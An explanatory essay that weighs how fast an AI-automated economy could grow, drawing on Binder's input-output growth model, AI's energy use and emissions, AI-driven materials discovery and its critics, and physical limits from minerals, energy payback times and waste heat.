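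The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, yet AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. If everything they did had become ten times as efficient, they must have done fifteen times as much of it. Some of the growth came from new users and some from more energy-intensive uses, such as making videos or completing tasks with many steps, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

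A rebound is a bigger problem for cutting emissions than for the argument from abundance. The customers in the example still get their extra parcels, so efficiency can leave people better supplied even when it doesn't reduce total oil use.

### Emissions

Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Green and intelligent* that by 2035 AI could cut emissions by the equivalent of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in just three sectors, while data centres would add 0.4 to 1.6 billion. To calculate the savings, they scored low-carbon products on how affordable, attractive and accessible they are, estimated how far AI could improve each score, and used the adoption curves of similar technologies to project the resulting sales.

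| Sector | Saving in 2035, billion tonnes a year | What AI is assumed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.8 | Raise the useful output of solar and wind by up to 20% |
| Meat and dairy | 0.9 to 3.0 | Make substitutes tastier and, in the higher case, as cheap as the originals |
| Cars and other light vehicles | 0.5 to 0.6 | Encourage shared rides and make electric cars cheaper |

More than half of the higher total depends on people switching from meat and dairy to substitutes. In that case, substitutes take 27 to 50 per cent of the market, against 8 to 14 per cent without AI's help. The main conclusion holds without this switch, because power and vehicles alone would save about 2.3 billion tonnes, still more than the highest estimate for data centres. Vehicles by themselves would save only about half a billion tonnes, so the conclusion depends mainly on the savings AI can make in the power sector.

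The range that Stern and colleagues use for data-centre emissions looks cautious, because the IEA expects about 0.35 billion tonnes in 2035, slightly below the bottom of that range. At the IEA's level, AI would need to deliver only 11 per cent of the lower saving to offset emissions from its data centres. But Stern and colleagues leave out rebound effects and any use of AI that increases emissions, such as finding and extracting more oil and gas. They also do not publish their data openly, so outsiders cannot easily check the scores. Their paper makes a good case that AI could offset its own emissions, but does not show that it is doing so.

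### Fusion and mining

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. Most designs hold the fuel as plasma, an electrically charged gas, inside a magnetic field. Keeping the plasma steady is difficult, and AI has helped. In 2022 Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a program in a simulator and let it control the magnets of a real machine in Lausanne, where it held the plasma in several shapes. In 2024 a Princeton-led team used AI on a machine in San Diego to predict one kind of instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead, early enough to adjust the controls and avoid it.

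These advances help with one part of the problem. In 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California, which uses lasers instead of magnets, first got more energy out of its fuel than the lasers had delivered. In 2025, it released 8.6 megajoules from a laser shot of about 2 megajoules. But the lasers draw around 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, so the facility is still far from being able to work as a power station. ITER, the large international machine under construction in France, plans to start using its full fusion fuel in 2039. The American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which works with DeepMind, has aimed to start its SPARC machine in 2027.

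For energy to cost "basically zero", as Hassabis forecast, AI would have to make fusion plants very cheap to build, as well as making fusion work. Fusion fuel would be cheap, but so is the uranium used in today's nuclear plants, where most of the cost comes from building the plant and paying interest on the loans.

In mining, the best-known case is KoBold Metals, an American company that uses AI to combine old maps, drilling records and surveys and to choose where to drill next. Its main project is Mingomba, a copper deposit in Zambia. Geologists already knew of the deposit, so AI did not discover it, but KoBold's drilling has shown more clearly how rich it is. AI can help turn a resource into a reserve, but people still have to build the mine. KoBold hopes to produce about 300,000 tonnes of copper a year from the early 2030s, a little over 1 per cent of current world output.

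### Predicted crystals and usable materials

New materials could ease many shortages at once, for instance by reducing the lithium that batteries need. AI has changed the first stage of the search for them, which is proposing compounds that might exist.

Google DeepMind's GNoME, published in 2023, starts from known crystals and changes them, often by swapping one element for another. A neural network estimates the energy of each candidate. A slower quantum-mechanical calculation then checks the promising ones, and its results train the network for the next round. A crystal counts as stable if no mixture of competing compounds has lower energy, because it should then have no tendency to break down into them. Microsoft's MatterGen, published in 2025, works more like an image generator. It starts with a random arrangement of atoms and refines it step by step into a crystal. Users can ask for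 a property such as stiffness.

Stern and colleagues repeat the headline figure that DeepMind's GNoME found more than 2 million theoretical crystals, over 45 times as many as scientists had identified before. DeepMind's own paper also gives a more useful figure of about 381,000, which counts only the new crystals that remain stable when compared with one another as well as with known ones. That is about eight times the 48,000 known before. Experimenters elsewhere had independently made 736 of GNoME's stable structures.

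To find out whether a predicted compound can exist, someone has to make it. The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, automates this work. Software trained on published papers suggests a recipe, robots mix and heat the powders, and an X-ray machine records a pattern that reflects how the atoms are arranged. Another program interprets the pattern, and if too little of the target has formed, the system tries a different recipe. In 2023 the A-Lab team reported making 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted, in 17 days.

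A group that included the chemists Robert Palgrave, of University College London, and Leslie Schoop, of Princeton, re-examined the X-ray data and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had made no new materials. They argued that in about two-thirds of the claimed successes, the product was probably a known compound. The predicted structures gave each metal its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in the real material two metals often share the same positions at random. The ordered and disordered versions can have very similar X-ray patterns, and the software did not check for the disordered one. The Berkeley team defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do.

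MatterGen faced the same objection. Its developers asked it for a crystal with a certain stiffness, and their partners made one of its suggestions, an oxide of tantalum and chromium whose stiffness was within 20 per cent of the target. In 2025 the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued that this material was a disordered compound first described in 1972 and included in MatterGen's training data.

Better AI might well avoid these mistakes. Palgrave and Schoop's group found the problem without new experiments, by reading the existing data more expertly, and a system that surpassed the best chemists should be able to do the same. Better reasoning would do less to speed up the steps after synthesis. The IEA describes an American laboratory where AI predicted the properties of possible battery materials 1,500 times faster than the standard calculation and cut years of screening to a few days. One candidate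 might reduce the lithium in a battery by about 70 per cent. Before selling such a battery, its makers have to show that it survives thousands of charges, does not catch fire and can be mass-produced at a competitive price.

Companies installed about 550,000 industrial robots in 2024, and annual installations have stayed fairly steady even as investment in AI for robots has soared. Some multi-purpose robots run for only one or two hours on a charge. To work a full human shift, they would need batteries that store about twice as much energy for their weight, which the IEA thinks would take around ten years at the current rate of improvement. If AI found a better battery material sooner, it would also speed up the development of robots needed for later discoveries.

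## How fast could a fully automated economy expand production?

If machines did all the work, including making more machines, physical output could double every one to two years with existing production methods. Reaching that pace would take several more years because today's economy has too few of the right factories. Economists who forecast small gains from AI mostly doubt that machines will do all the work, rather than how fast output would grow if they did.

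### From better-directed workers to very small machines

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper that Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call a rough research note, divides the process into three stages. In the first, people still do the physical work under AI direction. AI would watch workers through phones or other sensors they carry, advise them from moment to moment and reorganise the whole site. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double output per worker, that better-run organisations could triple it, and that office workers moving into manual jobs could double it again. Together, these gains would multiply output by twelve, which they round down to about ten.

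That tenfold figure looks too high. Well-run firms are productive partly because they have good workers, so the first two gains overlap. Bricklayers who worked ten times as fast would need ten times as many bricks and enough kilns to fire them.

Robot factories come next, once robots can do everything that manual workers do. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways that it would double in about a year at this stage. First, American manufacturers add value each year equal to about half of what their buildings and equipment are worth. This implies a doubling time of two years, or one year or less if factories ran day and night under AI management. Second, a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this to about a year because new robots also need new factories.

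They expect robots to become cheaper with practice, so that the stock's doubling time halves after every one to five doublings. Suppose it halves after every three, and the first three take a year each. The next three then take six months each, and the total time, 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … years, never exceeds six however many doublings follow, so something would have to stop the acceleration. Even on this schedule, the stock would grow more than a hundred-thousandfold before it was doubling weekly.

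The final stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines assemble things at very small scales. Small things are quicker to build, and Davidson and Hadshar point out that fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. They conclude that physical labour might eventually double in days or weeks. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls such comparisons weak evidence on their own and says that almost nobody works out how hard a particular technology would be to build. Unlike a fruit fly, which finds its food ready-made, an industrial machine needs refined metal and computer chips.

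### How an economy copies itself

In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, avoids speculative technology and assumes that machines replace every worker but nothing else about production changes.

His calculation starts from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for instance, shows how many dollars of ore and electricity go into each dollar of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and in 1945 projected America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed American tables cover 2017. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how fast they wear out.

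The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find it. For example, an invented economy has 100 identical machines and free labour. Each machine can make either three tonnes of steel or one new machine a year, and a new machine takes one tonne of steel. Five machines wear out each year.

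| Machines making steel | Machines making machines | New machines in a year | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 30 | 25 |
| 25 | 75 | 75 | 70 |
| 40 | 60 | 60 | 55 |

If only 10 of the 100 machines make steel, most of the other 90 stand idle because they don't have enough of it, while if 40 make steel, some of it piles up unused. The best split is 25 to 75, which gives a growth rate of 0.70 a year. Each new machine immediately starts helping to make others, so the number of machines doubles in ln(2)/0.70 years, or about one year.

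If poorer ore halved the steel each machine could make, the best split of machines would be 40 to 60 and the growth rate would fall to 0.55. This is a drop of only about a fifth, because shifting machines between the two industries would make up most of the loss.

Binder solves the same problem for 398 industries at once. If x lists the output of every industry, the equation is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx,

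where Ax is the materials that production uses up, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, B gives the stock of equipment each industry needs per dollar of yearly output, and g is the growth rate. Only one mix of industries lets all of them expand together with nothing left over, and its g is the von Neumann rate.

### What the costs do to the growth rate

Binder finds that if labour were free and factories kept their present hours, the economy would grow at a rate of 0.61 a year, doubling every 1.1 years. Real economies grow far more slowly because extra factories are useless without people to staff them. He then adds costs one after another. Each cell below gives the annual growth rate, with the doubling time in years in brackets.

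| Costs included so far | Present hours | Day-and-night running | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.61 (1.1) | 0.85 (0.8) | 1.38 (0.5) |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 (1.2) | 0.79 (0.9) | 1.26 (0.6) |
| Doubled mining and fuel costs | 0.51 (1.4) | 0.70 (1.0) | 1.20 (0.6) |
| Construction and delivery lags | 0.45 (1.5) | 0.59 (1.2) | 0.95 (0.7) |
| Consumption | 0.23 (3.0) | 0.32 (2.2) | 0.57 (1.2) |

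Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns, because robots don't need sleep but machines still need maintenance. That gives the headline range of one to two years.

The costs of robots and computing have surprisingly little effect on the doubling time. Binder assumes that a mass-produced robot body costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour around the clock, so it pays for itself in six weeks. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the doubling time at present hours is still only 2.1 years. However, the computing cost depends on an estimate of how much processing matches a human brain, and plausible estimates span four orders of magnitude, so a tenfold increase doesn't cover the full range.

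Metals barely affect the rate. Even if mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc took twenty times as much equipment, the rate would only fall from 0.79 to 0.75. Oil matters much more, because building four times today's stock of factories and equipment would use up most of the world's oil reserves. The fuel row doubles the cost of mining and fuel, which is meant to cover a switch to cleaner power and lowers the rate to 0.70. This is too optimistic. When Binder models the switch directly, using expected 2030 costs, he gets 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four-hour batteries. Adding lags and consumption to the solar case in the same way would lengthen the doubling time to roughly three and a half years.

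Lags hold back a fast-growing economy, because a half-built factory produces nothing while the rest of the economy doubles. Binder assumes an average lag of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, so six months is physically feasible, but the wait for a grid connection is often many times longer. An automated economy would have to generate its own power on site or get its permits much faster. If structures took two years on average, this alone would reduce the rate from 0.79 to 0.49.

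Consumption slows growth most, and engineering data is not enough to determine how much people would consume. In the last row, people reinvest about half of net output.

Tables for other rich countries give results similar to the American ones. Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of about a year is weaker support than it seems, because they credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting one of their two methods.

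### Converting the economy that exists

Machinery makes up 1.1 per cent of American output today and would make up 17 per cent in the mix of output that grows fastest. Construction would rise from about 5 per cent to 20 per cent. A shorter essay, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), estimates how long the change would take. Electricity generation, which is already large and needs a lot of equipment, would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

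Physical goods would become more expensive at first, because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and builders. Factories might hire more people for a while. Governments would therefore first experience the industrial explosion as shortages, like the current ones in turbines and memory chips but larger.

The timetable also affects Eric Drexler's case for sharing, which is strongest if leaders make a single decision about a thousandfold expansion. If the first two of the ten doublings together took six years and the other eight took one to two years each, the expansion would take 14 to 22 years, even if no resource ran short. That is very fast by historical standards, but long enough for several changes of government, and each new government could reconsider the agreement to share.

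### Why most economists expect much less

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known low forecast in 2024. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out his inputs. He assumed that AI could affect tasks worth 20 per cent of GDP, that automating 23 per cent of those would pay, that each would then cost 27 per cent less, and that labour accounted for 53.5 per cent of the value:

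0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066.

Total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and equipment, would rise by 0.66 per cent over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put higher values into the same formula and got 6.8 per cent.

Newer models have raised some estimates. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) estimates a productivity gain of about 20 per cent over a decade, based on experiments measuring how much consultants, analysts and managers benefit from better AI systems. But it does not exclude tasks that would be unprofitable to automate. Applying Acemoglu's assumption that only 23 per cent of tasks exposed to AI would be profitable to automate would reduce the estimate to under 5 per cent.

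*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's institute, models the automation of cognitive work in the United States up to 2030. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), American GDP in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 or 32 per cent larger in the paper's three scenarios than it would be without AI, and in the highest scenario AI does nearly a third of the economy's work. Binder's automated economy, running day and night and reinvesting everything, would add 32 per cent to its physical output in about six months.

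People close to the industry also forecast modest growth. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but the median forecast in each was growth of 2.5 per cent a year, compared with medium-run baseline forecasts of about 2 per cent.

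Acemoglu and Binder are largely answering different questions. Acemoglu's inputs amount to automating under 5 per cent of the economy, while Binder assumes 100 per cent. Acemoglu's formula also counts only the money that automation saves, not the extra machines that automated factories could build. Even if all tasks were affected and all were worth automating, it would give a one-time gain of about 14 per cent. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews several models that include machines making more machines, in which automating production leads to explosive growth. Binder also uses a different measure, counting physical output without converting it into GDP, because prices would change beyond recognition.

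So the dispute is mainly about whether and when full automation will happen. The evidence from 2026 partly supports both sides. In August, according to Fortune (2026), Acemoglu pointed out that there was little sign of wide adoption outside coding, and that employment in customer service and manufacturing had barely changed. A later revision of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reports that in October he acknowledged that AI agents had arrived sooner than he expected, but maintained that firms were still slow to use them in production.

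### What robots can do in 2026

AI systems now produce original proofs of long-open mathematical problems, while the robots Binder described in August 2026 could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Language models can also direct robot arms and fly drones. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly hopes to sell its full-sized Optimus for $20,000. Binder acknowledges that today's AI is not close to AGI and says his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

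He argues that AGI would solve the robot problem almost by definition, because robots lack only a cheap, competent controller. Some remote jobs, such as animation and mechanical engineering, require spatial reasoning and a feel for how objects move, so an AI that could do every remote job could also control a robot. The hardware seems adequate, since people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s and now perform surgery with them.

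This argument is persuasive for AI that can do every remote job. But an AI could do most office work, and disrupt the economy, without being able to wire a house. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate physical work later than office work, partly because developers have vast archives of documents to train on but must pay to record people using their hands. Remote-controlled robotic arms have also been worth their cost only in places people could not go.

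Short battery life is a smaller obstacle than it seems, even though Binder's robots work around the clock. Most machines in his economy would be factory arms, excavators and cranes, and many of these could run from a cable. A robot that worked half the time would still earn back its $30,000 cost in three months.

### Bottlenecks, regulation and demand

A few tasks that machines cannot do might hold back the rest of the economy. In a model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so human work, which improves slowly, restrains growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts this with a model by Davidson and others in which runaway growth remains possible despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

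Binder calculates that if people must still do one task in twenty, output can grow twentyfold before labour runs short, because everyone whom machines replace elsewhere can move to that task. The limit would be fourfold if people had to do one task in four. This assumes that displaced workers can learn the remaining jobs, which is plausible for caring or cleaning but much less so for maintaining the machines that make advanced chips. A shortage of a single chipmaking machine also might not show in a table of 398 industries, because the table averages over everything within each industry.

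Regulation could delay expansion further. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) includes it among nine arguments against a tenfold acceleration of growth, and leaves open how strongly governments would react. Binder thinks some government would always permit an automated economy, because one could be built almost anywhere and would soon make that country far richer than its neighbours. But that country would first need advanced chips, and the United States already restricts who may buy them. A handful of governments acting together could probably impose a long delay, though each would give up a great deal of money, and perhaps military strength.

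A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on a discussion forum objected that Binder's analyses show explosive growth to be possible but "say very little about its likelihood". The objection is fair, and it applies equally to the low forecasts, which assume partial automation much as Binder assumes full automation.

The remaining objection, that nobody would buy so much, is weak for the first several doublings of output. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. The need clearly exists, though whether the world's poor could pay for the extra output depends on who owns the machines.

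Past that point, the objection is stronger. People whose wants were nearly satisfied would have little reason to keep reinvesting half of their output. Binder expects them to do it anyway, because countries and companies that consumed more would fall behind those that consumed less. Rivalry would then drive the later doublings, and much of the new output might go into weapons and more factories.

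## Would energy, minerals or waste heat limit growth on Earth?

Waste heat would probably set the final limit. Energy use could grow about sixtyfold before its heat alone warmed the planet by much more than half a degree, and a few hundredfold before the warming became disastrous. Solar equipment could supply most of that energy, and the amount of equipment might one day double in weeks. Some minerals would run short much earlier, but people can usually find more or use something else.

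### How quickly can a power supply copy itself?

The energy payback time of a solar panel is the time it needs to produce the energy that went into building it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy that spent all its electricity on new panels could make one new panel a day for every ten it had. Its power supply could therefore grow by at most 10 per cent a day, and doubling would take at least ln(2) × 10, or about seven days. Free labour and free factories would not shorten this minimum, because every new panel would still need 100 megajoules.

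Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, so a fleet of them could not double in much less than eight months. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder tries to shorten this time using known physical methods and no nanotechnology. Much of the material in a modern panel is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors, but such durability matters little if the whole fleet doubles every few months. Binder's panel would last one year. It is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots would unroll over the ground and pin down with steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light so strongly that half a micrometre is enough. Batteries would store power for the night by turning iron ore into iron, then release it by letting the iron rust. Aluminium lines would carry the electricity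 to its users.

Building a solar power system with batteries and 1,000 kilometres of transmission takes 0.9 megajoules per watt of steady power. A watt is a joule per second, so the system generates that much energy in 900,000 seconds, or about ten days. Nearly two-thirds of the energy used to build it goes into cables, converters and pylons, and about a sixth into the panels.

| Design | Energy payback (days) | Shortest doubling time with factories and delays (days) |
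|---|---|---|
| Used on site, no batteries | 1.7 | 9 |
| Used on site, with batteries | 4.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 km away, no batteries | 12.3 | 23 |
| 1,000 km away, with batteries | 10.4 | 16 |

Batteries save energy over long distances, because a power line without them has to carry the midday peak and so needs about 2.5 times as much metal.

Factories slow the doubling because they also take energy to build, and in a fast-growing economy most of them are too new to have produced much. An aluminium smelting cell has to run for 16 days before it has used as much energy as it took to build. If factories needed as much equipment as they do today, the system in the last row would double in about a month. Either way, energy would no longer be the main limit on growth. Binder suspects that robots, vehicles and computer chips would be, because their supply chains are much longer.

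Parts of this design exist only in laboratories. Perovskite cells of this kind have converted 28 per cent of sunlight into electricity, but nobody produces them on a large scale. The batteries depend on a catalyst that has worked for hundreds of hours but would need to last a year. Binder also relied on an AI model to help design the system and to estimate how quickly robots could build the factories. The exact figures are not very reliable, but even a payback time ten times as long would still be under a third of today's.

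Fossil fuels also yield a quick return on investment, but Binder excludes them because burning them on this scale would release vast amounts of carbon dioxide long before they ran out. Fission could in theory match solar power, but reactors are large projects that take years to build, which is too slow for an economy that doubles every few weeks. He expects fusion plants to take even longer to build.

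Binder's panels yield about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, before losses in storage and transmission. To produce 100 terawatts, five times what humanity uses now, the panels would have to cover 2.5 million square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Algeria. Covering all the world's land would yield about 6,000 terawatts, or 300 times present use, but would leave no land for homes or farms. Floating panels could add more.

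### Ore, chemistry and substitutes

Mining companies look for new deposits only as they need them, so reserves are a poor guide to how much of a metal is left. World copper reserves were about 280 million tonnes in 1970, according to the United States Geological Survey (USGS, 2026). Miners have since extracted 712 million tonnes, yet reserves had grown to 980 million by 2024. Flanagan (2026), in *Copper*, estimates that identified resources total 1.5 billion tonnes and undiscovered resources another 3.5 billion. Together, these resources would last more than two centuries at the present output of 23 million tonnes a year, but only about eight years if output doubled every year.

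Miners generally take the richest ore first. They now dig and crush roughly 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper, and if the grade halved, they would crush 400. The grade drops far more steeply for caesium, a rare metal in Binder's panels. *Global pegmatite-hosted lithium, cesium, and rubidium resources* shows two groups of deposits, one with about 2.4 per cent caesium oxide and the other with 0.035 per cent. Miners who moved from the first group to the second would process nearly 70 times as much rock for the same amount of caesium.

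Chemistry also sets a minimum on the energy needed to make a material, whatever the method. In aluminium ore, the metal is bound to oxygen, and breaking those bonds takes at least 29 megajoules per kilogram of metal. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have hardly improved on that. A superintelligent chemist could therefore cut the energy used to make these metals by about half at most. Copper leaves more room for savings. Oxidising the sulphur in its ore releases more energy than freeing the metal requires, so most of the energy used goes into crushing rock, and better sorting or drilling could reduce that.

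Binder compares the materials his solar power system would need with world reserves. The last column below shows the reserves divided by the amount needed per terawatt.

| Element | Needed for 100 TW (million tonnes) | Needed for 1,000 TW (million tonnes) | Reserves (million tonnes) | Power at which need exceeds reserves (TW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | at most 0.19 | about 60 |
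| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 6.3 | about 70 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 6.0 | about 480 |
| Nickel | 26 | 259 | 140 | about 540 |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 980 | about 1,100 |
| Iron | 2,750 | 27,500 | 87,000 | about 3,200 |

Binder writes that tin would run short near 1,000 terawatts and copper only once panels covered most of the land, but by his own figures both metals would run short somewhat earlier. Copper would last until panels covered most of the land only if miners also found and extracted nearly all of the 3.5 billion tonnes that geologists think are still undiscovered.

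Iodine and caesium run short first, at a little over three times present energy use, but neither is essential. USGS's *Iodine* (2026) reports that the oceans hold about 90 billion tonnes of iodine. It is so dilute that extracting one tonne would require processing about 17 million tonnes of seawater. Caesium is harder to get from another source. USGS's *Rubidium* (2026) reports that two mines ran out of its main ore in 2018 and 2019, and Tuck's *Cesium* (2026) reports that scarcity has already pushed many users to substitutes. Binder thinks perovskite solar cells without caesium should be possible. If not, builders could return to silicon panels, which need neither element, and accept slower growth.

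Aluminium can replace copper in power cables and much electrical equipment. It takes about twice as much energy per kilogram to produce, but an aluminium cable weighs about half as much as a copper one that carries the same current, so the two take nearly the same energy to make. The drawback is that aluminium cables and windings have to be thicker.

In a note to Forethought's paper on the industrial explosion, Davidson and Hadshar argue, as Julian Simon did, that resource shortages have never capped economic growth. They add that the human body is a capable machine made mostly of carbon, oxygen and nitrogen, so advanced robots might not need scarce metals. This history may be a poor guide, though, because past economies took decades to double, which gave miners and engineers time to respond. Copper producers already struggle to keep up with demand that grows far more slowly than it would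 in an industrial explosion. McClelland (2026), in *Copper mine supply risks first decline since 2017*, reports that mined output could fall this year despite record prices, partly because ore grades are declining. A month later, Jamasmie (2026), in *Copper surplus to widen as refined output rebounds*, reported a forecast that the surplus of refined copper would more than triple in 2027, so this year's high prices may not last.

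### The case that material limits come sooner

Some writers expect metals and energy to limit each other. *The great energy descent (short version)* points out that renewable power needs metals, that extracting metals needs energy, and that the trucks and ships in the supply chain run almost entirely on oil. As ores get poorer, each new solar panel would take more energy to build, leaving less energy for everything else.

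This is a serious problem for a transition that begins with today's vehicles and furnaces, but it looks much less serious once an economy runs on electricity. Copper accounts for less than half a day of the ten-day energy payback time in Binder's design, so if poorer ore meant that copper took ten times as much energy to produce, the payback time would rise only to about 14 days.

The ecological objection is stronger because faster payback does not answer it. Heinberg, in *The Final Doubling*, notes that the world economy and the extraction of materials have both doubled in about 25 years. Over the same period, solid waste rose from about 3 million to 6 million tons a day. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Extra-Metabolic Energy* (2019) warns that deforestation, the loss of species and the build-up of waste may already have passed safe limits. Roos, in *Renewing power*, describes reports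 of destructive mining, miserable working conditions and toxic dumps associated with today's solar panels.

Robots could take over the dangerous mining jobs, but the rock they dug up would still have to go somewhere. At present ore grades, supplying the copper for 1,000 terawatts would mean digging up about 177 billion tonnes of rock, as much as copper miners now move in 38 years. The panels would cover at least a sixth of all land and contain some 60 million tonnes of lead, under plastic designed to last a year. Recycling would also have to be nearly perfect. If 5 per cent of the copper were lost each time the equipment wore out, replacing the loss would take 44 million tonnes a year, almost twice what the world's mines produce. Longer-lasting panels would reduce the annual loss once growth slowed.

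None of these drawbacks makes growth physically impossible. People could still decide, well before energy use reaches 1,000 terawatts, that they would rather keep the forests than keep growing, though rivalry between governments would add pressure to keep growing.

### Why energy use warms the planet

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it drives a car or runs a computer. The Earth can get rid of this heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to become warmer to radiate more. This warming would happen even if nobody burned fossil fuel.

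Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate the warming from the physical law that radiated power rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature. Leaving out feedbacks, their formula amounts to

ΔT = T × [(1 + q)^(1/4) − 1],

where T is the average surface temperature, 288 degrees above absolute zero, and q is the added heat as a share of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. The Earth reflects about 30 per cent of the sunlight that reaches it and absorbs about 122,000 terawatts. One per cent of that is roughly 1,200 terawatts, or 60 times present energy use. Radiating 1 per cent more heat takes a temperature about a quarter of 1 per cent higher. This comes to 0.7 °C at the surface, or 0.6 °C in the colder air from which most of the heat escapes to space.

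The table applies the formula to energy that adds its full amount as new heat, as nuclear power does.

| Doublings from today | Energy use (TW) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Surface warming before feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.02% | 0.01 °C |
| 6 | 1,280 | 1% | 0.8 °C |
| 8 | 5,120 | 4% | 3 °C |
| 9 | 10,240 | 8% | 6 °C |
| 10 | 20,480 | 17% | 11 °C |

Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that rapid warming of about 6 °C might be enough to make ecosystems collapse worldwide, and that 12 °C could make large parts of the Earth too hot for people to survive.

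The real warming would be greater, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Spread over the whole planet, 1,200 terawatts is about 2.4 watts per square metre. The greenhouse gases that people have added to the air trap about 2.7. Six doublings of energy use would therefore add almost as much heating as those gases already cause.

UC San Diego's *Outer Limits* describes the physicist Tom Murphy's calculation that if energy use kept growing at its historical pace, the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. Murphy offers this as proof that such growth has to stop, not as a forecast. The economist Noah Smith criticises Murphy's wider argument in *Murphy's Law* but accepts the point about heat. At 2.3 per cent growth a year, energy use would double about 13 times in four centuries. An automated economy that doubled every one to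 two years would complete 13 doublings in 13 to 26 years.

### Solar power and other ways to stay cool

Solar panels add less heat than reactors because most of the sunlight they catch would have warmed the ground anyway. Suppose 100 watts of sunlight fall on pale sand, which reflects 30 and absorbs 70. A panel in the same place might reflect 10 and absorb 90. All 90 watts would end up as heat, some in the panel and the rest wherever people use the electricity, so the Earth would gain 20 watts of extra heat. A panel that converts a fifth of the sunlight would therefore add one watt of heat for each watt of electricity, and one that converts two-fifths would add half a watt. On ground as dark as the panel, the panel would add no extra heat.

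A typical fission plant releases about three watts of heat for every watt of electricity, two at the plant and one where people use the power. All of this heat is new to the Earth's surface, because the energy would otherwise have stayed in the uranium. A fusion plant that drove steam turbines would be similar. If added heat were limited to 1,200 terawatts, we could therefore generate about 400 terawatts of electricity from fission, or 1,200 from Binder's panels on pale sand. Panels on darker surfaces would allow more, but many dark surfaces are forests or open sea. Power beamed down from solar panels in orbit would all become added heat, since that sunlight would otherwise have missed the Earth.

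The podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* presents waste heat as the hardest of Earth's limits to engineer around. Removing all the extra greenhouse gases from the air would still offset nearly 1,400 terawatts of it, but this could be done only once. Whiter roofs or reflective particles high in the atmosphere could reflect more sunlight back to space. To cancel the heat from a thousandfold rise in energy use, they would have to reflect about a sixth of the sunlight Earth now absorbs, which would harm crops and forests.

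### How large could an Earth-bound economy become?

A sixtyfold rise in energy use would give each of eight billion people about 150 kilowatts, compared with 2.5 today. How much more they could produce with it depends on how efficient each process can become. Smelting can become only about twice as efficient, so the output of new metal could rise roughly a hundredfold. Computing can improve much more. Shulman points out that a human brain runs on 20 watts, and if computers matched the brain's efficiency, 150 kilowatts would run the equivalent of 7,500 brains for every person.

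Shulman estimates that harvesting 5 or 10 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would provide a million watts per person. That is about 10,000 terawatts in total, more than Binder's panels could produce if they covered all the world's land. If reactors supplied it instead, the planet would warm by about 6 °C before feedbacks. Forethought's paper is more optimistic, allowing for a 1,000- to 10,000-fold rise in energy use. A 10,000-fold rise would exceed all the sunlight reaching the Earth, and even a 1,000-fold rise would make much of the planet uninhabitable if the energy came from reactors.

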